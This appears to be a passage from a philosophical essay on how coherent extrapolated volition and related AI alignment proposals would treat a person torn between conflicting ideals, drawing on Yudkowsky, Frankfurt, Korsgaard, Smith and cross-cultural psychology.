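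It is even harder to infer from these books what students today want. A student who reads Wang may not end up wanting to be undivided. *The Trouble with Wang Yangming*, in Made in China Journal, describes one interpretation in which his philosophy is liberating because it places moral authority in the individual's own mind and so seems to challenge existing authority. A student could admire Wang for that and ignore what he wrote about conflicting inclinations.

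The questionnaire results do not follow the books in any simple way either. Chinese students score near the top of the Dialectical Self Scale, although China's elite had to study the Confucian classics on being undivided for centuries. Anzaldúa and Lugones both drew on Latin American backgrounds to defend the plural self, yet Latin American students score near the bottom. These mismatches are smaller than they look, because the scale does not measure *cheng* and both women were writing about life between cultures in the United States. Still, someone who had read only the books would probably have guessed the scores wrongly, and would have no better basis for guessing whether Mina wants her conflict to end.

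## How does value extrapolation treat a person who is of two minds?

In his 2004 text on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky says that an AI should mostly hold back when it can't tell what someone would want, but he doesn't say which of Mina's ideals should take priority. The cultural worry arises when the AI combines the wishes of many people, because one set of rules in the text gives divided people less influence than settled ones.

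### What makes Fred's case easy

In Yudkowsky's example of "more the people we wished we were", Fred plans to murder Steve but hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Fred says that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped, but an AI that can read Fred's mind finds that this is a rationalisation. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he imagines his better self as a "celestial being of pure energy". People on Fred's fictional islands believe in such beings, so his hope might come only from the myth. But the AI predicts that as Fred matured, the hope would grow stronger even after he stopped believing in the myth. It also predicts that if Fred hated less, he would be horrified by his earlier plan.

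The last step is weaker than it seems, because many changes to Fred would produce someone who disowns part of who he was. A Fred with a weaker conscience, for example, would presumably despise his old scruples. The less hateful Fred is the right one to ask because he is the one Fred hopes to become.

Mina hopes to become more independent and also more dutiful. If the AI strengthened her independence, the resulting Mina would be appalled that she had nearly turned down a job to please her father, but if it strengthened her sense of duty, she would be appalled that she had nearly left him. Asking which hope would grow over the years doesn't help, because the answer may depend on the choice the AI is trying to inform. Living alone in a new city might make her prize independence more, and looking after her father might deepen her devotion to him.

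Yudkowsky saw part of this problem. He thought extrapolating people's wish to be better could make their choices easier or harder to predict. Someone who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer. But someone unsure what kind of person to be may carry that uncertainty into "hundreds or millions of other decisions". For Mina, these could include where she lives, whom she marries and what she does every Sunday.

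### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how far an AI can rely on an extrapolation. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them with something more elegant.

Spread is unpredictability. If there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, and the AI can't narrow it down any further, your volition about bananas is spread out.

Muddle is self-contradiction. For example, you are muddled if you would not want a banana if you got it, but would complain indignantly if you didn't. Someone can also be muddled by refusing to think. Suppose Fred believes a diamond is in box A. He is muddled if he won't consider that it might be in box B, won't discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and would still be indignant to find box A empty.

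Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At a short distance, they would readily agree with the wish once it was explained. At a medium distance, they would need a long education before the wish seemed obvious. At a long distance, they would find the wish incomprehensible. Yudkowsky puts Fred's change of heart about Steve at a medium distance.

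Whether Mina's volition is muddled depends on how she would feel about each outcome, so being torn today does not by itself make it muddled. In the table below, "regrets it" means that she would wish she had chosen differently, not just that she would feel sad.

| If she goes | If she stays | What the AI should conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Glad she went | Regrets it | Her volition is to go |
| Regrets it | Glad she stayed | Her volition is to stay |
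| Regrets it | Regrets it | Her volition is muddled |
| Glad she went | Glad she stayed | No muddle, but there is spread if the AI can't predict her choice |

The case in the last row may be the most common, since people often adapt to the lives they choose. A woman could agonise for months over two options and then be content with either, and CEV would not treat her as contradictory.

Distance is harder to apply to Mina because it assumes one current self who hears the explanation. She might readily accept an explanation that she really wants to go when she is among her friends on Friday, but find the same explanation absurd at her parents' table on Sunday.

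Yudkowsky says the AI must not guess when spread and muddle make the result too chaotic. It should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down safely. If humanity's course depends on decisions people have not yet made, it should keep the options open and wait. An AI that treated Mina this way would leave the decision about the job to her. This is sensible, but waiting is not always neutral, because Mina stays if nobody acts before the firm's deadline.

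### Giving settled wishes more weight

CEV is a proposal for humanity as a whole, and Yudkowsky did not expect the AI to manage individual lives. He imagined it choosing a small set of background rules that work like laws of nature. Mina's divided wishes would matter mainly as a small part of humanity's combined wishes.

That total gives more weight to agreement between people's extrapolated wishes when they support it with "stronger emotions or more settled philosophy", and less weight to opposition when it is muddled. Yudkowsky remarks that 10% of humanity might offset 60% if the 10% felt strongly and without contradiction, while the 60% had a weak, muddled preference.

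He gives no formula, so the one below is only an illustration. Muddle runs from 0, for someone with no inner contradiction on the question, to 1, for someone whose wishes cancel out completely.

weight = strength × (1 − muddle)

Suppose everyone's wish has a strength of 1. Sixty people with a muddle of 0.9 weigh 60 × 0.1 = 6, so ten people with no muddle outweigh them with 10. A muddle of 0.9 is extreme, but a smaller one is enough if the ten have the stronger preference, as the 10% do in Yudkowsky's remark. If their wish has a strength of 3, they weigh 30, and the two sides are equal when the sixty have a muddle of 0.5.

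Suppose two populations of equal size disagree about whether the AI should end ageing, one of the background rules Yudkowsky would like to change. Everyone cares equally about the question. In one population, many people want their parents to live forever but also feel that each generation should make room for the next, and the average muddle is 0.4. In the other, it is 0.2. For every hundred people, the first population has a weight of 60 and the second has a weight of 80, so the second outweighs the first by a third only because its members are less muddled.

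It would also matter which side wanted the change. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to be cautious about saying "yes" and to "listen carefully for 'no'", so muddle should weaken a demand for action more than it weakens an objection. Suppose muddle reduces the weight of an objection half as much as it reduces the weight of a demand. If the more muddled population objects to ending ageing, its objection weighs 80 per hundred people, which equals the other population's demand. If the more muddled population wants to end ageing, its demand weighs 60 against an objection of 90. Under rules like these, divided people could still block many changes, but they would have less say over what the AI did.

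### Would this put some cultures at a disadvantage?

These rules would disadvantage East Asians only if contradictory self-views produced muddled wishes, and no study has shown that they do. A student who agrees that she often contradicts herself may know exactly what she thinks about ageing. The muddle figures above are invented, and scores on the Dialectical Self Scale cannot be converted into them.

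The muddle would also have to concern the question at hand, because Yudkowsky applies the discount to wishes in a particular domain. Mina could lose influence over a question about duties to parents and keep all her influence over whether anyone may torture strangers. But if one culture were more divided than another about the family, the rule would reduce its influence on the questions where its members saw the most to be said for both sides.

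Yudkowsky demoted the weighting rules in the same paper. He came to think he had conflated CEV as a first step, in which the AI would ask humanity what kind of system it wants, with CEV as a system to live under. He decided that the rules belonged to the second, as options people could choose later. He did this because he feared that rules built around compromise would make it too hard for humanity to replace the programmers' first attempt with something much better, not because the rules were unfair to divided people. He allowed that the first step might still include the rules if they didn't make that replacement too hard.

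So it would be wrong to say that CEV, as Yudkowsky left it, gives consistent people more votes. But people may be divided about what kind of system they want, and the AI would still need some way of counting them. Yudkowsky might dislike giving people less weight for being conflicted, judging by his response to a related idea. When someone asked about giving wiser and kinder people more weight, he strongly disliked the suggestion because "it smacks of disenfranchisement".

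Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later online restatement of the proposal, still says that a few people with a strong preference can counterbalance many with a weak one. Its explanation of coherence doesn't mention a discount for muddle. But weighting by strength alone could also discount mixed feelings, if an AI mistook them for weak ones. Mina strongly wishes both to go and to stay, but an AI that subtracted one wish from the other would conclude that she hardly cared.

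### Would a better-informed Mina still be torn?

A defender of CEV can reply that extrapolation would resolve most people's inner conflicts before the AI counted anything. Yudkowsky gives several reasons why people who disagree might come to agree. They may be wrong about simple facts, have missed a better solution, be acting on impulses that would matter less in the people they wish they were, or have desires they wouldn't want the AI to include. The same could be true of the two sides of one person. Mina may be wrong to believe that her father couldn't manage without her. Given another week, she might think of asking the firm to let her work from home every second week.

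This is a good reply for conflicts that rest on mistakes. But if Mina knew more, she might also find better reasons on both sides. She would learn from a full account of her father's health what he would lose if she left, but not how much his loss should count against the life she wants for herself.

Philosophers also debate whether ideal reflection would lead to one answer. In *Ethics and the A Priori*, Michael Smith (2004) holds that what people have reason to do depends on what their idealised selves would want them to do. The idealised self serves as an adviser rather than an example to copy. A perfectly calm Mina might tell her father about the job over dinner. The actual Mina would lose her nerve, so her idealised self might want her to write him a letter instead.

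Smith's adviser has a "maximally coherent" set of desires. Overton (1996), reviewing an earlier article by Smith, quotes one method for making desires more coherent, which is to add a more general desire that justifies the specific ones. Mina might come to want above all to be someone others can rely on but not command. This would justify both her ideals, and she might take the job and ring her father every evening. But she could also make her desires coherent by wanting above all to repay the people who raised her, and independence would then come second. Overton points out that many different states may serve equally well, and asks why a person should care about unifying all of her desires. That question applies to muddle too, since Yudkowsky's rules treat muddle as a reason to trust a wish less.

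Smith thought that idealised desires could not justify what people do if those desires were arbitrary, so all fully idealised people would have to want the same things. An idealised Mina could then be torn only about which choice best served those desires. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, argued that Smith had not adequately justified thinking either that reasons require this convergence or that we can expect it.

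In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith calls his argument for convergence a failure. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger, who becomes a utilitarian, and Shcanlon, who becomes a contractualist. Each carefully considers the other's premises, rejects them on grounds that satisfy him, and ends up with a coherent outlook. To say which of them is the ideal reasoner, we would need to know what is worth wanting, but the ideal reasoner was supposed to tell us that. An independent Mina and a dutiful Mina could disagree in the same way, even if each had all the facts and understood the other's point of view perfectly.

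Smith still defends idealisation. He now argues that an ideal agent must want everyone to be able to learn and to satisfy their desires, and must want not to interfere with anyone, including the agent's own future selves, in doing so. This might rule out a Mina who made it impossible for herself ever to come home, or a father who hid the firm's letter. But Mina could go or stay without violating either requirement, so her adviser would still have to weigh one life against the other.

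### Asking Mina how to idealise her

If Mina is also divided about how she wants the AI to extrapolate her values, the AI could ask an idealised Mina, but it would first have to choose between an independent version and a dutiful one. Either version would probably approve of how she had been extrapolated, because she would now value the trait that the process had strengthened. An AI that turned Mina into someone who cared only about money could probably get her approval too. Approval after the fact is therefore poor evidence that the AI chose the right process.

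The order of the steps may matter too. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to extrapolate people as they would grow up together, because a version of someone who made every decision alone in a padded cell would be a poor guide to what that person wants. But Mina would grow up differently if she spent ten simulated years mainly with her friends and then ten with her family than if the order were reversed. By the end she would have heard the same arguments either way, but the early ones might have shaped how she judged the later ones.

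Yudkowsky makes a similar concession about the proposal as a whole. The programmers have to start with some definition of wanting, and the AI then works out what definition people would prefer. Different starting definitions might all lead to much the same result, or they might settle at different endpoints, each best by its own standard. He responds to the second possibility with "okay. Whatever", provided the result is a good place to live. That is reasonable if all the endpoints are good. But the programmers' choice of definition could then determine which version of Mina spoke for her, possibly without her or them ever knowing.

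Yudkowsky also says that he wouldn't object to a limited search. If one plausible definition of "want" produced no agreement among people, the AI could extrapolate further or try a different order of steps. He says it should try only a few possibilities and must not force agreement where there is none, and that a human judge should check that the answer makes sense. He was thinking of disagreements between people, but because the search aims only for coherence, it would also favour interpretations on which each person is undivided. If Mina came out torn under one order of steps and set on leaving under another, a search like this would keep the second result. The bias would probably be small, since the AI would try so few possibilities.

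The lack of a single answer also matters less for some questions than for others. Hardly any version of Mina that she would recognise as herself wants her father to be ill and alone, or wants to take the job by lying to him. An AI could act on the wishes these versions share and let her decide the rest.

### Helping without resolving the conflict

Arbital treats disagreements between people in much the same way. If people's extrapolated wishes agree that nobody should be killed by a hostile AI but differ over pizza toppings, a friendly AI should prevent the killing and not interfere with the toppings. If the wishes appear to agree on nothing, the programmers have probably defined volition badly.

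Arbital also discusses a person whose preferences are circular. On her pizza, she prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. The AI should still help her despite this inconsistency. It could offer her all three at once and see which she picked, or give her the one she would enjoy most. It could let her choose and only make sure that the pizza wasn't poisoned. Or it could work out what she would ask for if she learned that her preferences were circular. If her answer depended too much on how the AI explained this to her, the AI should go back to one of the other options.

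The advice is humane, but it is harder to apply to choosing a life than to choosing a pizza. Mina already sees both options side by side and knows that her ideals conflict. Measuring how much she would enjoy each life would favour whichever made her feel better, but she also wants to do right by her father. Letting her choose is the part of the advice that best fits her case.

The restatement also changes the part of CEV that causes the difficulty. Yudkowsky wrote of people being more who they wished they were, while Arbital's version gives them better self-knowledge and, to some degree, more self-control. More self-control would help Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who knows which of his desires he wants to resist, but it wouldn't help Mina decide which of hers to resist. The Arbital article also notes this problem, saying that self-control raises further questions about which parts of the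 self should control which others.

Several recent papers on AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend or value, avoid relying on a fully resolved self. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) criticises CEV for treating an idealised state, reached partly by resolving internal inconsistencies, as a truer reflection of people's values than their messy current preferences. This is partly unfair to Yudkowsky, who allows muddle to remain, writes that a CEV "has no moral authority", and sees no obligation to change his own opinions to match it. But the criticism still has force, because an AI that acted on extrapolated wishes would shape people's lives whether or not they regarded it as an authority.

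*Positive Alignment* (2026) aims for human flourishing without assuming that it leads to a coherent endpoint. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) keeps an idealised target but adds a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that no extrapolated wish can override. Suppose an AI predicted that an idealised Mina would be glad to have been told, falsely, that her father had given his blessing. An AI built on CEV might tell her so if idealised humanity approved of kind lies, but an AI with this floor could not. Above the floor, the paper defers to pluralism instead of guessing at humanity's final values, so an honest AI could tell Mina what each life would probably be like without choosing one for her.

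Even this help could influence which Mina the AI finds. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that preferences have several layers, that it is unclear which should have authority, and that people partly form their preferences while interacting with AI systems. If Mina discussed the job with an AI every evening, she might gradually decide to leave because of the questions it asked. A later extrapolation would then find a wish that the AI had helped to create. Yudkowsky wanted to avoid something like this. He thought people should work out their own philosophies and that a CEV would harm them by arguing with them or displaying its reasoning, so he wanted one that would "shut up and help". A silent AI would put less pressure on Mina, but it would give her no chance to object to the version of her it had consulted.

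## Would a norm of wholeheartedness impose one culture's ideal?

Requiring the idealised Mina to be wholehearted would impose an ideal on her, but probably not one that belongs to a single culture. The objection that it does belong to one treats several kinds of inconsistency as the same. A related objection, which is harder to answer, is that some people, who could live in any culture, are torn about who to be and don't want anyone to settle the matter for them.

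### The charge as an argument

Written out, the charge has four premises:

1. Cultures differ in how readily people accept a contradictory self.
2. The difference concerns what people value, and not only how they describe themselves.
3. Wholeheartedness forbids the kind of inconsistency that some cultures accept.
4. Nothing independent of culture justifies requiring people to be wholehearted.

If all four are true, an AI that extrapolates everyone as wholehearted imposes one culture's ideal on the others.

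The evidence for the first premise is fairly good. People in East Asian samples describe themselves in more contradictory terms on average, though the gap is small and may partly reflect how people tend to answer questionnaires. It is harder to say whose ideal the AI would be imposing. Students in Guatemala and Turkey described themselves in less contradictory terms than students in England or the United States, which weakens the charge that the ideal is Western.

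The second premise goes from how people describe themselves to what they value, and people can call themselves inconsistent without valuing inconsistency. The best evidence for the premise is that acquaintances liked consistent students better in the United States but not in Korea, since liking people for a quality is one way of valuing it. But that finding is about behaving alike in different roles. Nobody has asked people in several countries whether they want the conflicts among their ideals to end. The Confucian classics also weigh against the premise, because they taught generations of Chinese schoolboys that a divided heart was a fault.

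The argument fails at the third premise. Wholeheartedness permits nearly everything the questionnaires measured, because it concerns only which wishes a person endorses. The critic therefore uses "inconsistency" to mean opposite traits and shifting roles when citing the evidence, but conflicting ideals when describing what wholeheartedness forbids. The third premise is false if the word means traits and roles throughout, and the first premise has almost no evidence if it means conflicting ideals throughout.

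A critic could repair the argument by pointing to people whose ideals, and not just their manner, change depending on who they are with, since Frankfurt's standard does rule that out. One could reasonably guess that such people are more common where behaviour varies more from role to role, but no study has checked this.

The critic could also worry that an AI would misapply the norm. Frankfurt can distinguish a daughter who defers from one who doubts, but an AI has to infer the difference from what she says and does. If it mistook Mina's deference for doubt, it might remove the deference too.

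### Does acting require an undivided self?

A norm that comes from one culture can be justified everywhere. Surgeons in every country have reason to wash their hands, wherever the practice began. The fourth premise is therefore about more than the origin of wholeheartedness.

*Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* connects wholeheartedness with a picture of the self that has long dominated Western humanist philosophy, in which people author their actions by reflecting, deciding what matters and holding themselves to it. Inner conflict then looks like a failure of authorship. If Frankfurt's ideal makes sense only within this picture, its justification depends on culture more than it appears to. But the essay also describes Marx, Nietzsche and Freud as early critics of the picture, so Westerners have been arguing about it since the nineteenth century.

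Frankfurt bases the ideal on the ability of all human beings to step back from their own thoughts. To make a decision is to make up one's mind, which he regards as something the mind does to itself. He thinks other animals can't do this because they never take themselves apart, and so "cannot put their minds back together". If he is right, people in any culture can be divided, and they repair some of that division whenever they decide.

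Korsgaard, in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, argues more directly from the need to act. She is answering the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that no deep fact makes someone the same person from one year to the next. Korsgaard thinks that even if Parfit is right, people have practical reasons to regard themselves as unified. She asks the reader to imagine that the two halves of their brain disagree about what to do and send the limbs conflicting orders, so that neither half achieves anything. People have to resolve such conflicts because each of them has "only one body with which to act". Mina likewise has to decide whether to take the train, even though she has two ideals.

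Korsgaard adds that a person who deliberates thinks of herself as choosing between her desires for reasons, not just waiting to see which one she acts on. Such a person therefore has to identify with some principle for choosing. The argument also extends over time, since a career or a friendship takes years. Mina can't have either unless she treats the woman who will be living in the new city next March as herself.

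None of this depends on whether Mina lives in Seoul or Cleveland, but it may require less unity than wholeheartedness does. Korsgaard compares a unified person to a state, which forms when people living on the same territory adopt a way of making decisions together. Its citizens don't have to agree. A parliament can pass a law by 51 votes to 49, and the state still acts as one. Mina similarly needs a way to reach a decision and enough steadiness to carry it out. She might identify with a principle such as keeping her promises, which would hold her to the job once she had accepted it, and still be torn about which life she wants.

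Feldman and Hazlett also distinguish choosing from resolving. For them, resolving a conflict requires judging that one option is better, and they describe four situations in which a person can reasonably choose without doing so. The options may seem equally good, they may seem impossible to compare in value, the matter may be too complicated for her to tell which is better, or the choice may change her values and leave her without a stable standard to judge by. The last situation fits Mina well, because a year of living alone could change how much independence matters to her.

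They also argue that picking a side can make things worse. In one of their examples, a woman is unsure about having a child because she is committed both to her own autonomy and to continuing her family line. If she sides with autonomy, she betrays the other commitment. If she then dismisses her wish for a child as something her parents forced on her, she may still have the wish but feel that it isn't her own. Frankfurt allows for ranking one commitment below the other, but that would help only someone who already ranks them.

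Korsgaard's argument has even less force for extrapolation, because the idealised Mina never has to act. The actual Mina has to answer the firm, and the AI has to decide whether to intervene, but the idealised Mina only advises. She can report that she is still torn, which would be disappointing advice but might be accurate.

So the need to act justifies reaching decisions in every culture, but it doesn't justify requiring people to be wholehearted. Frankfurt's other argument, that a divided will tends to defeat itself, gives people everywhere a reason to want to be settled. But even if Mina has a reason to want something, an AI isn't entitled to assume that she wants it. Smokers have good reasons to want to quit, but an AI that recorded every smoker as wanting to quit would be wrong about some of them.

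### Four rules applied to Mina

An AI that extrapolates Mina needs some rule for her conflict, even if the rule is to leave it alone. The table compares four.

| Rule | What the AI concludes about Mina | Whom this favours | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make her wholehearted | She wants to go, or she wants to stay, and has no doubts | Whichever ideal is slightly stronger | The AI needs some other reason for picking a side |
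| Ask how she wants her conflict treated | Whatever she answers | People with settled views about their own conflicts | She may be divided about this too |
| Keep the conflict and leave her options open | Both ideals count, and she should choose | People who can wait, and anyone who gains from delay | The firm's deadline |
| Require only that her ideals fit together | She wants a life with room for both | People whose ideals can be combined | Some ideals don't fit, and a neat account can be false |

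Making people wholehearted turns small leanings into large ones. Suppose a thousand people share Mina's conflict between independence and staying with their parents, and each leans towards independence by 55 to 45. If the AI extrapolates each of them to the nearest undivided version, all thousand will want independence. CEV acts where extrapolated wishes agree, but here the AI would have produced the agreement itself. It would need a further rule to pick sides in any other way. Making people wholehearted suits those who want to be settled and don't much mind how. It would be kind to Mina if she said that she could live with either answer but not with another month of conflict.

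**Asking her** is the closest to what Yudkowsky proposed. The AI would ask whether her wish to please her father should count, and she might answer yes on Sunday and no on Friday. It could then ask which answer she wants it to use. If she is divided about that too, the method becomes circular, because the AI has to idealise her before it can ask her.

The circularity may affect fewer people than it seems to. Someone can be torn about the job and quite sure that no machine should decide it for her. Suppose half of the people who are divided about their ideals are also divided about how an AI should treat that division, and each further question halves the group again. After three questions, one in eight would still be divided. By then, though, most people would probably have no opinion, and the AI would be collecting answers they had made up on the spot.

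Feldman and Hazlett think that a person who wishes she only wanted a child, and would like to be rid of her contrary desire, isn't ambivalent, because she has already sided with having a child. If so, an AI that asks Mina whether she wants to lose her wish to stay may just be asking which wish she sides with. But Mina could also want the conflict to end without caring which wish she keeps. The AI should therefore ask her about ending the conflict separately from asking about either wish.

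The AI could ask the actual Mina these questions and stop there. Yudkowsky thinks a helpful friend should do roughly this, dropping an argument if Fred has heard it and still disagrees. Simply asking Mina would avoid the circle, but it would lose part of the point of extrapolation, since she may be wrong about her father's health or what the job involves. The AI could tell her the facts first and then ask.

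To preserve a person's conflict, an AI has to be able to tell a torn person from an indifferent one. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) proposes a model of preferences that does this by keeping the evidence for an option separate from the evidence against it. A torn person has plenty of both, and an indifferent person has little of either. *NRR-Phi* (2026) proposes a way for software to store ambiguous statements, such as "I love them, but being with them hurts." It records the two halves with equal weight and marks them as conflicting, so that a system doesn't have to treat one half as the real message. Nobody has yet tested whether this helps the people who say such things.

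There is a positive reason to leave the choice to Mina. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) discusses Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the fight against the Nazis and staying with his mother. If he decided by deliberating, he would remake himself in the process, which would give his choice a significance that a coin toss could not. An AI that simulated a resolved Mina and acted on her answer would leave the actual Mina with the result of deliberation she had not done. A supporter of CEV could reply that the simulated Mina deliberated too, but the student's choice is significant because he has to live as the man it made him, and the simulated Mina would not go on to live as the person her choice made her.

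The rule can also be unkind. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* cites research in which people in conflict felt uncomfortable and put off and avoided decisions. If Mina begged for help making up her mind and the AI kept restating both of her ideals, it would be imposing its own ideal, that mature people live with contradiction. A pupil of Zhu Xi could object to that as reasonably as a Daoist could object to compulsory wholeheartedness.

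**Making her ideals fit together** has the best cross-cultural evidence. Students who felt that their opposite tendencies made sense together were better adjusted in all six countries where psychologists surveyed them, including Japan. Under this rule, Mina might want to take the job, ring home every evening and move back if her father falls ill. She could still be unsure whether she is more a daughter or more her own woman.

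*Constructive Alignment* includes a similar requirement, called inner coherence. Its example is someone who works to support a family and then works so much that the family suffers. The proposal adds up a person's inner conflict over time, optionally giving less weight to conflict in the distant future, and sets a limit on the total. The choice of weights can change which options fall within the limit. Suppose that deciding to go would cause Mina 8 points of conflict in the first month and half as much in each month after that, while continuing to waver would cause 3 points a month. Over a year with every month weighted equally, deciding totals about 16 points and wavering 36, so a limit of 20 would allow only the decision. If each month instead counts half as much as the one before, deciding totals about 11 and wavering about 6, and a limit of 8 would allow only the wavering.

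So whoever sets the weights and the limit decides how long a person may remain ambivalent. A limit of zero would be stricter than Frankfurt's view, which lets contrary desires remain, and closer to Wang Yangming's. *Constructive Alignment* mainly addresses conflict between layers of preference, such as a daily choice that undermines a deep commitment. Mina's two ideals are both deep commitments, so the total might not include the conflict that troubles her most.

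An account can fit well and still be false. An AI that rewarded neat accounts would accept Fred's rationalisation for killing Steve. The account also has to be true, and Mina has to recognise it as hers.

The most defensible approach seems to be to ask Mina first and, if she is divided about that too, to keep her options open. If the AI wrongly leaves her torn, she can still ask for help in settling the matter, but if it wrongly treats her as settled and acts on that, she may become someone with no wish to reopen the question, and nobody will discover the mistake. This argument doesn't depend on any culture's view of contradiction, though the deadline weakens it. With her permission, an AI could ask the firm for another fortnight, but it can't keep all her options open for ever.

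### People who differ from their culture's average

Using one rule for everyone would be better than trying to avoid imposing an ideal by giving each culture its own rule, such as wholeheartedness for Americans and preserved conflict for Koreans. Under separate rules, two women with the same hopes and the same kind of father, one in Seoul and one in Cleveland, would get different treatment because of how other people in their countries answered a questionnaire.

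Many people would also get the wrong rule. Suppose two groups' scores on the Dialectical Self Scale follow bell curves of equal width with averages half a standard deviation apart, roughly the gap between Canadian students from East Asian and European homes. About 40% of each group would fall on the other group's side of the midpoint between the averages. Even with averages a full standard deviation apart, about 31% would. These figures understate the policy's errors, because the scale doesn't measure whether people want their conflicts resolved. Someone on the expected side of the midpoint might still get a rule she would hate.

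The labels "Western" and "Eastern" may not work well even for whole groups. University of the Philippines researchers describe a study at several sites in which these labels did not predict how analytically people thought, and the Filipino sample closely resembled the Slovak one. Nationality would also be useless for classifying the Asian Canadians in many of these studies, or Anzaldúa's mestiza.

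An AI that can extrapolate Mina's volition must know an enormous amount about her, so her country's average score would add almost nothing. Culture might be a reasonable first guess only if the AI knew nothing else about her. Her culture should count in the form it takes in her own ideals. If she wants to be a good daughter in the way her grandmother would understand, the AI will find that wish in Mina without needing to know where she was born.

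Existing models handle such cases differently. *Whose Norms?* (2026) gave language models scenarios in which one person's preference could clash with the norm of another person's culture. Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral models tended to favor the norm, while Llama and GPT models tended to favor the preference. If Mina's father expected her to stay because daughters in his town do, the answer could favor him or her depending on which chatbot she used. The models' uncertainty was also a poor guide to which cases people found hard to judge, with a best correlation of 0.24 between a model's uncertainty and people's.

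### The habits of the AI itself

A language model might also bring cultural leanings to the extrapolation. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural Tendencies in Generative AI*, put the same questions to OpenAI's GPT and Baidu's ERNIE in English and Chinese. According to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*, both models gave more group-minded and context-sensitive answers in Chinese, and asking them in English to answer as a Chinese person had a similar effect. But the finding may not be robust. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, tried similar tasks with more questions and eight models, and found that language made almost no difference overall. They wrote their own questions because the original ones were not public, and they made the models give reasons, which could have changed the answers. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026),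 in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, tested one American and one Chinese family of models on eight tasks, some with images; Kaiping Peng, one of the researchers, had helped propose naive dialecticism. Neither the models' country of origin nor the language reliably reproduced the human differences, and on some tasks the models' answers were more sensitive to context in English. So there is little reason to expect Mina to get a more dialectical extrapolation just by switching to Chinese.

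These studies did not test how models handle a person's conflicting ideals, but related work suggests that models tend to tidy up contradictions in any language. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) found two small models one-sided when weighing an answer against a challenge to it. Training for accuracy improved their first answers but not this skill, though training them against objections they had generated themselves did help. In *What Did They Mean?* (2026), GPT, Gemini and Claude models responded to ambiguous social situations, such as a friend who hadn't repaid a loan, and 63 of the 72 responses gave advice that assumed one reading of the situation. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) is closest to extrapolation because it tested AI imitations of real people. The imitations' opinions on regulation followed from their politics more neatly than the real people's did. *Psychometric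 Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) suggests one possible cause: training may reward models for coherent and proper answers. An AI with this habit could make Mina wholehearted in its extrapolation without being told to, and its programmers might mistake the result for a discovery about her.
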